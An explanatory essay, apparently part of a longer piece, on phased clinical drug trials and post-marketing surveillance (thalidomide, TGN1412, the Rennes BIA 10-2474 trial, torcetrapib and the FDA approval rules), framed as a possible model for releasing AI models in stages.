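# Phased clinical trials and post-marketing surveillance as a model of staged exposure

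## How drug regulation came to separate testing from selling

Phased clinical testing takes a new drug from the laboratory to the public in stages. Researchers test the drug on cells and animals, then usually on a few dozen people, then hundreds, then thousands. If the results hold up, a regulator (in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration, or FDA) permits the company to sell the drug. The company and the regulator then watch for harms that the trials missed, which is called post-marketing surveillance. Under this principle of staged exposure, more people are exposed to a possible hazard only after someone has reviewed the evidence from a smaller group.

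AI developers face a related choice between releasing a new model to everyone at once and releasing it in steps to larger and larger groups of users, which is called graduated release. Whether drug regulation is a good pattern for graduated release depends on how the drug system works and on the failures that shaped it.

### The steps in outline

Before any person takes a new drug, the company developing it tests it in the laboratory and on animals. In the United States, the company then sends the FDA an Investigational New Drug application, or IND, with the animal results, manufacturing details and a plan for the first human trial. The FDA has 30 days to review it, according to *Step 3*, the agency's public guide to clinical research. If volunteers would face an unreasonable risk, the agency can impose a clinical hold, an order that delays or stops the trial. An institutional review board,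 a committee that protects the people in a study, must also approve the plan, according to Junod's history *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*.

Human testing then runs through three phases, which normally follow one another but may overlap. *Phases of an investigation*, a federal rule in the eCFR (the online US Code of Federal Regulations), defines the phases. The numbers below come from that rule and the FDA's guide.

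| Step | People who take the drug | Purpose | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | None | Signs of toxicity, a starting dose | The company applies to begin human trials; the FDA can object |
| Phase I | 20 to 80, sometimes 100 | Safe doses, first side effects | The company; the FDA can impose a hold |
| Phase II | Up to several hundred patients | First evidence of benefit, common side effects | The company; the FDA can impose a hold |
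| Phase III | Roughly 300 to 3,000 patients | Large comparison of benefit and harm | The company applies to sell; the FDA approves or refuses |
| Phase IV and surveillance | Several thousand in a study, plus everyone who uses the drug | Harms that trials missed | The FDA can withdraw approval |

Between phases, the company decides whether to continue, and the regulator can block it from continuing. The regulator has to give permission only before the drug is sold. This permission, called approval, covers a stated use, and a company needs adequate data from two large controlled trials before applying for it. The FDA estimates that about 70% of drugs move on from Phase I, 33% from Phase II and 25 to 30% from Phase III. At those rates, six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human testing get through all three phases.

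An adverse event is any harm that follows taking a drug, and it is called an adverse reaction if the drug caused it. A patient who has a heart attack a week after the first tablet has suffered an adverse event, but nobody can tell from that one case whether the drug caused it. To find out, researchers need a control group of similar people who receive an older treatment or a placebo (an inert imitation) instead of the new drug. They also need randomisation, which means assigning people to the groups by chance.

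The British statistician A. Bradford Hill showed the value of randomized controlled trials shortly after the Second World War, when he tested the antibiotic streptomycin against tuberculosis. Britain could not afford enough of the drug for everyone, and the shortage justified choosing patients by lot. Random assignment prevented a common bias, since doctors tended to pick their healthier patients for new treatments. Hill's trial lacked only blinding, in which neither patient nor researcher knows who is getting which treatment, because the researchers did not want to give the control patients useless injections. Hill published the results in 1948, but the method spread slowly. Junod cites an expert's estimate from 1951 that 45% of clinical trials still had no control group.

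### A law that left testing alone

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infections, without testing it on animals or people. The solvent was a poison chemically related to antifreeze, and the product killed more than 100 people. The FDA could act against it only because the label called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not. Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to send the FDA evidence of safety before they sold a new drug.

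Under the 1938 Act, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA raised no objection within sixty days, a period the agency could extend to 180. Drugs still under test had even less supervision. The Act let the FDA write rules for them, but the agency did not use that authority to regulate trials until 1961. The pharmacologist Louis Lasagna told a Senate hearing that experimental drugs reached patients with no FDA regulation of any sort. The resulting evidence was often worthless. William Goodrich, the FDA's chief counsel, later described how a company physician would leave samples with a local doctor, who would write back, "I tried it out on eight patients and they all got along fine."

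### Thalidomide in Europe

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1957 as a sedative and sleeping pill. Limited animal studies had suggested that it was not toxic, according to *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* reports that West Germans were taking a million doses a day by 1960. The drug also relieved morning sickness. According to Vargesson's *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, it was advertised as completely safe and sold in 46 countries, and doctors passed free sample packets on to pregnant women.

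No study had looked for harm to the embryo. The drug blocks the growth of arms and legs if taken between day 35 and day 49 of pregnancy, according to *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)*, a biographical article on an American heart specialist who investigated the epidemic. Doses that did this might cause the mother nothing worse than drowsiness, so doctors who monitored only her had no reason to worry.

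In 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Germany, sent questionnaires to the parents of malformed babies and to their doctors. About a fifth of the mothers reported taking thalidomide. When Lenz asked every family specifically about the drug, half reported taking it, according to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Lenz told Grünenthal of his suspicion on 15 November and a meeting of paediatricians on 20 November. William McBride, an obstetrician in Australia, had independently noticed the same pattern and reported it to Distillers, which made the drug for Britain. Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide before the end of November.

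Thalidomide damaged more than 10,000 children worldwide. Vargesson writes that nobody will ever know how many women took it in pregnancy. Without that number, no one can calculate the rate of harm. Individual doctors were seeing affected children for at least two years before anyone put the cases together. Taussig learned of an affected baby born by 1959, and of a rapid rise in cases every year after that.

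### "Investigational" tablets in the United States

Thalidomide did not go on sale in the United States until 1998, and then only under tight restrictions. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who reviewed the first application, deserves the credit popular accounts give her for keeping it off the market in the early 1960s, but some 20,000 Americans took the drug anyway.

The William S. Merrell Company applied in September 1960 to sell thalidomide under the name Kevadon. Kelsey had joined the agency only a month earlier, and her supervisors gave her the file because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review, as she recalls in *Autobiographical Reflections*, a memoir on the FDA's website. Kelsey and two other reviewers, a chemist and a pharmacologist, all found gaps in the application. The pharmacologist raised a question about absorption, because animals took up so little of the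 drug that their tolerance of large doses was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. The clinical evidence consisted of about thirty doctors' reports, most of them closer to testimonials than to studies. The reviewers had to tell Merrell what was missing within each sixty-day period, or the company could have started selling the drug by default.

Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed peripheral neuritis, a painful tingling in the limbs, after long use of thalidomide. She reasoned that if a few months of the drug could injure an adult's nerves, up to nine months of it might injure a fetus. Merrell had one study in pregnant women, and it covered only late pregnancy. The company offered to print a warning on the label but declined to do further research. By her own account, Kelsey did not foresee missing limbs. She held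 the drug back because nobody had shown it to be safe, which is a more useful test than trying to guess the harm in advance.

While its application was pending at the FDA, Merrell was giving the drug away. By Tantibanchachai's figures, it sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients, at least 207 of them pregnant. These doctors were officially investigators, but Merrell's instructions to its sales representatives, which the FDA obtained only in 1962, described the exercise as a way to familiarise doctors with a product about to be approved. According to Kelsey's memoir, the company told some physicians that they need not bother much about keeping records. Many patients did not know that the drug was experimental, and their doctors did not always understand this either. Some tablets were also passed on by people who were not doctors, and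 WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024) describes a mother who got her pill from a colleague.

Merrell was deploying thalidomide under the name of an experiment. The drug went to twenty thousand people, more than six times the upper end of a typical Phase III trial today, without the evidence that a modern company would need to leave Phase I. Most of the distribution had no control group and no meaningful follow-up, so almost nothing that happened to these patients could have changed anyone's decision about the drug. While Kelsey was asking Merrell for data on thalidomide in pregnancy, Merrell's tablets were going to pregnant women whose outcomes nobody was recording.

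A legal definition of an experiment would not have helped by itself, because in 1960 very few duties applied to experiments. Current US rules define an experiment as any use of a drug except the use of a marketed drug in medical practice (eCFR). The definition does not require that anyone learn from the use, so Merrell's giveaway would have counted as an experiment too.

The missing records mattered most when the tablets had to be recalled. Merrell told the FDA on 30 November 1961 that Grünenthal was withdrawing the drug. According to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*, Merrell sent warning letters in December to the 37 American doctors named in its application. The FDA assumed that no other doctors had received the drug. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962, in a letter that suggested there were other recipients. After Taussig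 had shown Kelsey her photographs and case histories from Germany, the agency demanded a full list on 11 April. Two weeks later it received more than 1,000 names, and inspectors set out to visit each doctor and collect the remaining tablets. On 20 July, nearly eight months after the German withdrawal, the FDA commissioner heard that the recall was complete.

The FDA used these visits and birth statistics to trace ten malformed babies to Merrell's trial stock and at least seven to thalidomide that women had obtained abroad. Tantibanchachai says all seventeen were born to trial patients, but Kelsey's breakdown is safer to rely on because she was at the agency during the inquiry. She did not think the count was complete, and no one knows how many miscarriages and stillbirths the drug caused.

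Poor information about who had the drug also confused the search for the cause. H. Weicker, an investigator with a hunch about the German malformations, wrote to hospitals across the United States to ask whether they had seen the same thing. Only Cincinnati, Merrell's home city, reported cases. Weicker had been led to believe that thalidomide was already on general sale in America, so the scarcity of American cases looked to him like evidence that the drug was not the cause.

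### The 1962 amendments and the 1963 rules

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1958, first about prices and then about the quality of testing, but his reform bill had stalled. His circle leaked Kelsey's story to the *Washington Post*, which put it on the front page on 15 July 1962. The bill became law on 10 October.

The U.S. Congress's *Drug Amendments of 1962* ended the automatic approval of new drugs when the government did not object. No company could sell a new drug until the government had approved it, and the government had 180 days to either approve it or offer the company a hearing. Companies also had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The law required "substantial evidence" that a drug does what its label claims, defined as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. Junod points out that this standard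 was not especially high, since a new drug did not have to be better than existing ones and Congress passed over stronger legal wording. But the law was strict about method, so companies could no longer support an application with favorable letters from doctors.

The provisions on testing seem aimed at Merrell's conduct. They let the government require animal results before any human trial, and a signed promise from each investigator to supervise the patients personally and not pass the drug to anyone else. Companies would have to keep records of the trial and report the data. Senator Jacob Javits added a clause requiring investigators to tell people that a drug was experimental and obtain their consent. The clause excused investigators who thought consent "not feasible" or, in their professional judgment, contrary to the patient's interests, though later summaries often describe the requirement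 as universal.

In 1963 the FDA issued regulations that made the use of these powers routine. They set up the IND system and fixed the division of human testing into three phases. A company now had to give the FDA the name of each investigator it added, report at least once a year, and report any alarming side effect immediately. Investigators had to record who received the drug. These rules replaced scattered, unknown recipients with an enrolled population, meaning a known list of people who have agreed to take part and whom researchers follow up and can tell to stop taking the drug.

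Not all companies complied. Kelsey mentions dimethyl sulfoxide, a drug that spread widely among investigators in the years after thalidomide, and again the FDA learned only afterwards who had it.

Approvals of new single drugs fell from an average of 46.2 a year before the amendments to 15.7 a year in the decade after, according to Tantibanchachai, and critics blamed the law for raising drug prices and overriding patients' choices. The approval counts do not show how many useful drugs were lost, because they do not separate useful drugs from the ineffective ones that the law was meant to stop.

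*Two Thalidomide Disasters*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, raises a more awkward objection, that the new rules would not have caught thalidomide. Two drug researchers it quotes, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, argue that laboratories did not commonly use the strain of rodent that would have revealed the defect, and that an application of ordinary size might have contained too few cases to notice. The American figures give the second point some support. About 1% of Merrell's patients were known to be pregnant, and the FDA traced ten malformed babies to that group. At the same rates, a trial of 3,000 people would have included about thirty pregnant women and produced one or two affected babies, which doctors could easily have put down to chance. The objection has much less force against the rules on distribution, because under the 1963 rules the FDA would have known which doctors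 held the tablets even if a trial had missed the harm.

### Britain's Yellow Cards

If even a properly run trial could have missed the harm thalidomide caused, someone had to keep watching for harm after a drug went on sale. Britain, where pharmacies had sold thalidomide as Distaval, set up a system for this in 1964. The Committee on Safety of Drugs asked doctors to report any suspected adverse reaction on a yellow card, and the Yellow Card scheme still runs, now also online. Sir Derrick Dunlop, the committee's chairman, set out the scheme's principles in letters that year. At first only doctors could report, and they did so voluntarily. Patients have been able to report since 2005, according to Testing Treatments.

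The *Report of an Independent Review of Access to the Yellow Card Scheme*, from an inquiry the British government announced in 2003, sets out the reasoning. A wholly new medicine may reach the market after tests on as few as 1,500 patients, which is enough to show the more common reactions. Rarer ones may appear only when far more people take it under less controlled conditions. The scheme received around 500,000 reports of suspected reactions in its first four decades.

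The committee also sent information back to the medical profession. In *Happy 50th birthday, Yellow Cards*, Aronson (2014) recalls that he started medical school in 1964 and that his first pharmacology handout was a yellow sheet from the committee. It warned that chloramphenicol, an antibiotic, could cause agranulocytosis, a dangerous loss of white blood cells.

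## How Phases I to III widen exposure step by step

Years before a drug goes on sale and doctors can send in Yellow Cards about it, the company developing it has to decide how much to give the first volunteer and what would justify stopping. Many of today's rules for those decisions come from two Phase I trials that injured healthy people, in London in 2006 and in Rennes, France, in 2016.

### Choosing the first dose

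Researchers extrapolate the first human dose from animal studies. They give groups of animals larger and larger doses to find the highest one that causes no significant increase in harm compared with untreated animals, called the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL). The FDA's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials* (2005) describes the standard American method for converting the NOAEL into a starting dose for healthy adults.

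The method usually scales doses by body surface area, which gives a lower, safer human dose than scaling by weight. For rats, researchers divide the NOAEL, in milligrams per kilogram, by 6.2. They repeat the calculation for each species using its own factor, normally take the lowest result, and divide it by a safety factor of at least 10. The safety factor allows for people being more sensitive than animals, and for harms that researchers can't detect in rats, such as severe headaches.

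BIA 10-2474, the drug in the Rennes trial, illustrates the calculation. The Portuguese company Bial was developing it mainly as a painkiller. In three-month studies, rats tolerated 10 mg per kilogram a day. Dividing by 6.2 gives 1.6 mg per kilogram, or about 97 mg for a person who weighs 60 kg, and the safety factor lowers the highest recommended first dose to just under 10 mg. The *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016), from the expert inquiry that France's medicines agency, ANSM, set up after the trial, gives almost the same figure before the safety factor, 96 mg. Bial's first volunteers received only 0.25 mg.

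The NOAEL is based on the absence of observed harm in animals, so it can be misleading if the drug acts more strongly on human cells. Researchers can instead start from the minimal anticipated biological effect level, or MABEL, the lowest dose they expect to have any measurable effect in a person. They estimate it partly from experiments on human cells, which show how much of the drug binds to its target at each concentration and how the cells respond.

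The European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepts either benchmark. Under its *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks*, the choice depends on how uncertain the animal evidence is, and healthy volunteers should normally start below the dose at which the drug is expected to become active. But very low starting doses add steps to the trial, and a patient with advanced cancer who receives an ineffective dose bears the burdens of a trial with little chance of benefit. The EMA accepts that a very low start may be wrong for some patients.

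### TGN1412 and the ten-minute interval

TGN1412 was an antibody that switched on T cells, a type of immune cell, by binding to CD28, a molecule on their surface. The German company TeGenero hoped to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases with it. Monkeys had received 50 mg per kilogram without obvious harm. The FDA's method converts that to a maximum starting dose for humans of about 1.6 mg per kilogram. TeGenero chose 0.1 mg per kilogram, a sixteenth of that maximum.

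On 13 March 2006 the research company Parexel gave the drug to six healthy men, and a placebo to two more, in its unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), the hospital doctors who took over the men's care, describe the case in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*. The infusions began at 8 a.m. and were given ten minutes apart. Within 90 minutes all six treated men were ill, with symptoms such as headache, nausea and back pain. Their T cells were releasing large amounts of cytokines, the chemical signals that drive inflammation. Within 16 hours the men were critically ill, with damaged lungs, failing kidneys and abnormal clotting throughout the body. All six survived, but two needed intensive organ support, for 8 and 16 days, and one of them had patches of dead tissue on his fingers and toes.

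Regulators tested the same batch and found no contamination and no error in manufacture or dosing. The problem was the dose itself, which by later estimates was enough to occupy about 90% of the CD28 molecules on the men's T cells. *Living in LALA land?*, a review of antibody engineering, attributes part of the difference between monkeys and humans to how they carry CD28 on their cells. Accounts of the warning signs before the trial differ. Suntharalingam and colleagues write that the earlier studies had shown no such cytokine release, while a later review, *TGN1412: From Discovery to Disaster*, says that low-level release in monkeys and too few tests on human cells should have prompted more caution.

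Six men were injured instead of one because the infusions were scheduled so close together. Headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after infusion, so at least five of the eight volunteers had already been infused before the first symptom could appear. A two-hour pause after the first man received the drug would probably have spared the other five.

The British government asked a group of experts under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, to investigate. The group made 22 recommendations (Day, 2006, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*). For drugs as risky as TGN1412, it wanted researchers to dose one person and wait long enough for a reaction to develop before dosing anyone else (Pharmafile, *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials*). This is now called sentinel dosing. The group also endorsed the use of MABEL, which a drug industry task force had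 proposed (PharmaTimes, *UK report recommends greater caution at Phase I*). In 2007 the EMA included both measures in its first guideline on first-in-human trials.

### The "3+3" rule

A sentinel participant can reveal a harm that affects nearly everyone within hours. But if a drug seriously harms one person in ten, a single sentinel has a 90% chance of being unharmed. Researchers therefore treat several people at each dose before raising it.

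In cancer trials, where the volunteers are patients and doctors accept some toxicity, the traditional rule for raising the dose is "3+3". Doctors treat three patients at one dose. If none has a serious toxic effect, the next patients receive a higher dose. If one does, doctors treat three more patients at the same dose, and raise it only if none of the new patients has a serious toxic effect. Once two patients at a dose have had one, the researchers stop raising the dose and normally settle on a lower one.

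Suppose the true probability of a serious toxic effect at some dose is *p*. There are two ways for the trial to go up. All three patients can escape, which has probability (1−p)³. Or exactly one of the three can be harmed, with probability 3p(1−p)², and the next three can all escape, with probability (1−p)³. Adding the two routes gives

chance of going up = (1−p)³ + 3p(1−p)⁵

| True rate of serious toxicity | Chance that the trial goes to a higher dose |
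|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 50% | 17% |

A dose that seriously harms half of all patients therefore has about a one-in-six chance of passing. Applying the rule again at the next dose partly makes up for this. If that dose is at least as toxic, the chance of passing both is no more than 3%. The rule can also end a trial too soon. A drug with a 10% toxicity rate at each of five doses has only a 61% chance of getting through all five, so in about four trials out of ten the researchers would stop early and might settle on a dose that is too weak. Harms that occur in one patient in a hundred hardly affect the result.

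One problem with 3+3 is that it uses only the results from the current dose, which come from six patients at most. In 1990 the statisticians John O'Quigley, Margaret Pepe and Lloyd Fisher proposed the continual reassessment method as an alternative. It fits a dose-toxicity curve to the results from every patient so far. The next patients receive the dose whose estimated toxicity rate is closest to a chosen target, such as 25%. Later versions add a limit on the risk of overdose. In simulations, these designs generally find the right dose more often than 3+3 and treat fewer patients at doses too low to help them. They still depend on toxicity rising fairly smoothly with dose, so that results at low doses give some warning of what will happen at higher ones.

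### BIA 10-2474 and the fifth day

In the Rennes trial of BIA 10-2474, the low doses gave almost no warning of harm. The drug blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down a cannabis-like substance the body makes. Bial hired Biotrial, an experienced research company, to run the Phase I trial, which began in July 2015. Volunteers joined in groups of eight, six on the drug and two on placebo. The early groups took a single dose, which rose from 0.25 mg to 100 mg across the groups, and two volunteers in each group took theirs before the other six. Later groups took 2.5, 5, 10 or 20 mg daily for ten days. By January 2016, 84 volunteers had taken the drug without a severe reaction, according to *Acute Neurologic Disorder from an Inhibitor of Fatty Acid Amide Hydrolase* (2016).

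The next group began taking 50 mg a day on 6 January. On the evening of the fifth day, one volunteer went into hospital in a serious condition. The other five took their sixth dose at eight the next morning. Biotrial had not waited for the results of the sick volunteer's brain scan, and ANSM's experts infer that it did not at first suspect the drug. Dosing stopped later that day.

The first volunteer was brain-dead within three days of falling ill. Four of the others developed neurological symptoms. Two of them still had problems with memory or coordination when they left hospital, and two recovered without apparent lasting damage. The sixth had no specific symptoms. The effect of the last dose is hard to judge because the volunteer who died had not taken it.

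The experts found that the trial had broadly followed the rules for first-in-human studies and that the animal tests had given no clear reason to keep the drug from people. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition*, a 2026 review, gives more weight to the animal evidence. It lists several animal deaths, as well as weakness and poor coordination even at doses below the toxic range. The experts also knew of deaths in monkeys, but these occurred at doses far above any the volunteers received.

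The experts' main criticism was that nobody had changed the plan as human results came in. Animal data had suggested that blocking the enzyme completely would take 10 to 40 mg, but in the volunteers 5 mg was almost enough. Higher doses could therefore add little to the intended effect, but they could make the drug act more on other targets in the brain, which the experts considered the most likely cause of the injuries. The plan still included doses up to 100 mg, the maximum that Bial had derived from animals.

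The dose increases should also have become proportionally smaller as the trial went on. Instead, the daily dose doubled at each earlier step and then rose two and a half times at the last, from 20 to 50 mg. When the 50 mg group started, the latest measurements of how the drug built up in the blood came from the 10 mg group. The 20 mg results, which were not yet ready, would have shown the first signs that the drug was building up faster than the dose was rising.

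Biotrial's stopping rule was weak as well. The protocol required the trial to end if four of the eight people in a group had severe reactions. Two would have been enough under the 3+3 design, which doctors developed for cancer patients who might benefit from the drug. Healthy volunteers get no medical benefit to offset the risk, so the threshold in Rennes should have been lower than in a cancer trial.

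The daily-dose groups had no sentinel, and everyone in them took the drug at the same time. A sentinel would have helped only if the wait before dosing the others had been long enough. If one volunteer had started a day before the rest, the others would have been on their fourth dose when that volunteer fell ill. The delay has to be longer than the harm's latency, the time between exposure and the appearance of harm, which nobody knows before a first trial.

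The experts sharply criticized the culture around the trial, warning of "the supremacy of rules over common sense and scientific logic". They recommended raising doses in smaller steps near the top of the range, obtaining results from the preceding dose before each increase, and widening access to data from other companies' Phase I trials.

According to *The effects of inhibition of fatty acid amide hydrolase (FAAH) by JNJ-42165279*, the FDA meanwhile put every trial of an FAAH blocker on hold, including one of a Johnson & Johnson drug that did not resume until December 2016. *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reports that American and European regulators eventually concluded that the harm was specific to Bial's molecule. Hundreds of people had taken other FAAH blockers without similar injuries.

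The EMA's revised guideline, adopted in July 2017 and effective from February 2018, covers trials that combine several parts, as the one in Rennes did. Companies now have to justify a maximum exposure as well as a starting dose, and to set out in advance how emerging results will change the planned steps. *Revised guideline on first-in-human clinical trials* (2017), the agency's announcement, also mentions criteria for stopping a trial and continuous review of new data.

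### What Phase II adds

Phase I establishes a range of doses that people can tolerate but usually provides very little evidence that the drug treats anything. Another FAAH blocker, from Pfizer, did well in Phase I but had too weak an effect in Phase II. Testing a drug in healthy volunteers usually cannot show whether it relieves an illness, so Phase II brings in patients who have the illness. These patients are often older than Phase I volunteers and may be taking other medicines, so they can suffer harms that healthy people do not.

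The Johnson & Johnson trial that the FDA interrupted is a typical early Phase II study. Researchers at 20 sites in the United States, Canada and Australia randomly assigned patients with social anxiety disorder to 25 mg of the drug or a matching placebo for 12 weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was receiving the drug. The researchers chose 25 mg because they predicted from Phase I results that it would block the enzyme in the brain 24 hours a day.

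Other Phase II trials test several doses at once, each in a different group of patients. If 20 mg works as well as 40 mg, the company can take the lower dose into Phase III and expose thousands of people to less of the drug.

### Why Phase III needs thousands of patients

Phase III tests whether the drug improves the outcomes that matter to patients, compared with a placebo or the best existing treatment. A drug that beats a placebo may still be worse than the treatment patients already take. Where an effective treatment exists for a serious disease, withholding it is usually unethical, so researchers often give all patients the standard treatment and add either the new drug or a placebo.

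The smaller the effect a trial has to detect, the more patients it needs. If a treatment cuts the share of patients who suffer a bad outcome from 50% to 30%, researchers need about 90 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If it cuts the share from 10% to 8%, they need about 3,200 in each group. Many useful drugs for common diseases have small effects like the second one.

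Heart attacks and deaths are also slow to accumulate. Researchers can save years by using a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as blood pressure or tumour size that stands in for the outcome patients care about. A trial that uses a surrogate also needs far fewer people, because blood pressure can be measured in every patient, while only a few will have a heart attack during the trial.

A drug can improve a surrogate measurement without helping the patient. The surrogate may be correlated with the disease without causing it. Even if it does cause the disease, the drug may do harm through another mechanism that the surrogate does not measure.

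### Looking at the results before the end

A large trial may run for years, and if the drug is killing people, researchers need to know before the planned end. But the doctors treating the patients should not see the results as they come in, because the results could change how they treat people and whom they enrol. Companies therefore use a data monitoring committee, an independent group of doctors and statisticians, to review the results at planned interim analyses while everyone else remains blinded. The committee can recommend that the company continue, change or stop the trial. The company makes the final decision, though it would be hard to justify ignoring a warning about deaths.

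Each look at a trial's data is another opportunity to mistake chance for a drug effect. Researchers usually call a difference significant if its p-value, the probability that a drug with no effect would produce a difference at least as large by chance, is below 5%. With one look, an ineffective drug therefore has a 5% chance of producing a significant difference. With five equally spaced looks, each at the 5% standard, that chance rises to about 14%.

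Researchers therefore set stricter thresholds for early looks, commonly using the O'Brien–Fleming boundary. In a trial with five equally spaced looks, they can stop for benefit only if the p-value is below about 0.000005 at the first look, 0.0013 at the second, 0.0085 at the third, 0.023 at the fourth and 0.041 at the last. This keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5%. The early thresholds are strict because a drug that seems highly effective after a few dozen events often seems ordinary after a few hundred.

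Committees usually accept weaker evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. Stopping a good drug by mistake is a loss, but patients should not have to keep dying until the evidence of harm is as strong as approval would require.

### Torcetrapib

Pfizer's torcetrapib looked like one of the most promising heart drugs of its time. It raised HDL, often called "good" cholesterol, more than any drug on the market, and people with high HDL have fewer heart attacks. In Phase II it also raised blood pressure somewhat, but Pfizer judged the increase acceptable and began a Phase III trial called ILLUMINATE.

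The trial enrolled 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease. All of them took atorvastatin, a standard drug that lowers LDL, or "bad" cholesterol. Half also took torcetrapib and the rest took a placebo. After a year, torcetrapib had improved the surrogate endpoints, raising HDL by about 72% and lowering LDL by about 25%.

On 2 December 2006 the monitoring committee recommended stopping the trial after counting 82 deaths among patients on torcetrapib and 51 among the others. Pfizer ended the trial and all other work on the drug the same day. Philip Barter and his fellow investigators published the full results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2007. By then the count was 93 deaths against 59. Patients on torcetrapib had a 58% higher risk of dying, and major cardiovascular events were 25% more common among them.

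A simple comparison of 82 deaths with 51 gives a p-value of about 0.007. ILLUMINATE was about a third of the way through its planned follow-up, and at that point the O'Brien–Fleming threshold for benefit would have been below 0.001. If the committee had required evidence that strong for harm, it would have had to let the trial continue.

A much smaller trial could not have settled the question. Torcetrapib caused about one extra death for every 220 people who took it. In a Phase II trial with 150 patients in each group, the same rates would have produced about two deaths on the drug and one on placebo, a difference too small to raise concern.

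It is still not entirely clear why torcetrapib killed people. The drug raised systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two usual readings, by about 5 points, and also raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. These effects may explain the deaths, in which case HDL might still have been a sound target. But two later drugs of the same class, dalcetrapib and evacetrapib, raised HDL without torcetrapib's toxicity, and neither prevented heart attacks. A fourth, anacetrapib, reduced major coronary events by a modest 9%, but probably because it lowered harmful cholesterol. HDL was therefore a poor surrogate even apart from torcetrapib's side effects.

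ILLUMINATE still worked as a safety system. About 7,500 people took torcetrapib in a trial where researchers were counting deaths in both groups. If Pfizer had sold the drug on the strength of its cholesterol results, many more people would have taken it, and their doctors would have had little reason to suspect it when a patient who already had heart disease died of it.

### Who gets through the approval gate

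If a drug succeeds in Phase III, the company sends the FDA the full results of its human and animal studies, manufacturing details and a proposed label. The agency's own statisticians and doctors reanalyse the data, and its inspectors may visit factories and trial sites. There must be substantial evidence that the drug works, a standard set in 1962, and its benefits must outweigh its risks for the use on the label.

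Few drugs get that far. In a study of drug programmes from 2011 to 2020, the trade group BIO found that 52% passed Phase I, 29% passed Phase II and 58% passed Phase III, and that the FDA approved 91% of the drugs companies then submitted. Multiplied together, these rates mean that about 8% of the drugs that enter human testing reach the market, close to the 6% or 7% that the FDA's own estimates imply. In BIO's figures, Phase I eliminates the most drugs, 48 of every hundred that start, against about 37 in Phase II and 6 in Phase III, whereas in the FDA's, Phase II eliminates the most, about 47, against 30 in Phase I and 16 or 17 in Phase III.

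Not all of these failures count as dangers averted. Many of the drugs did not work, and companies dropped others for commercial reasons. Companies also know the regulator's standard and seldom submit a drug they expect to fail it, so the high approval rate at the end does not necessarily mean the regulator is lenient.

The FDA approves some drugs before anyone knows whether they help patients live longer or feel better. Since 1992 it has granted accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases if they improve a surrogate measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The policy grew out of the AIDS epidemic, when patients were dying faster than ordinary trials could finish. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the trial fails. Since a 2022 change in the law, the agency can also require that the trial be under way before approval.

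Accelerated approval comes with a duty to check the surrogate. Regular approvals often rely on surrogates too, but do not automatically carry that duty. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* covers a *JAMA* study of two decades of FDA approvals for adult cancers. Most were regular approvals that relied on surrogates and extended a drug to a new use.

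### From two pivotal trials to one

The large trials on which an approval rests are called pivotal trials. For decades the FDA normally wanted two of them, partly because the 1962 law used the plural "investigations", and the agency's public guide to clinical research describes two as the norm. In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner and the head of its biologics centre announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the agency will now normally accept one adequate and well-controlled trial together with confirmatory evidence (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). That evidence can come from a second trial, research on how the drug works, animal studies, related drugs or diseases, or records of patients in ordinary care.

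The new policy is based on existing law, which has allowed approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997, as Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* points out. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined every new drug the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that one was already the most common number of supporting studies from 2017 onwards. According to AJMC, a publication on managed care, the policy will mainly affect drugs for common diseases, because drugs for cancer and rare diseases had often needed only one trial.

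After the announcement, the FDA issued revised draft guidance, which Arnold & Porter analyses in *FDA issues revised draft guidance on demonstrating substantial evidence of effectiveness* (2026). Reviewers will weigh the design and persuasiveness of the single trial, the strength of the other evidence, the seriousness of the disease, and whether a second trial would be ethical and feasible. One trial is therefore a starting point for negotiation with the agency, which can still ask for two.

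A second trial protects against chance and against mistakes in the design or conduct of the first, such as an unusual group of patients or a careless research team. At the usual standard, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing beneficial in one trial, and a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing so in two independent trials. A single larger trial with a stricter threshold gives similar protection against chance, but it repeats any mistake on more people, whereas a separate trial has some chance of exposing it. Evidence from animals or from the drug's mechanism is a weak substitute for a second trial, since TGN1412 had reassuring animal results and torcetrapib had a persuasive mechanism, yet both harmed people in trials.

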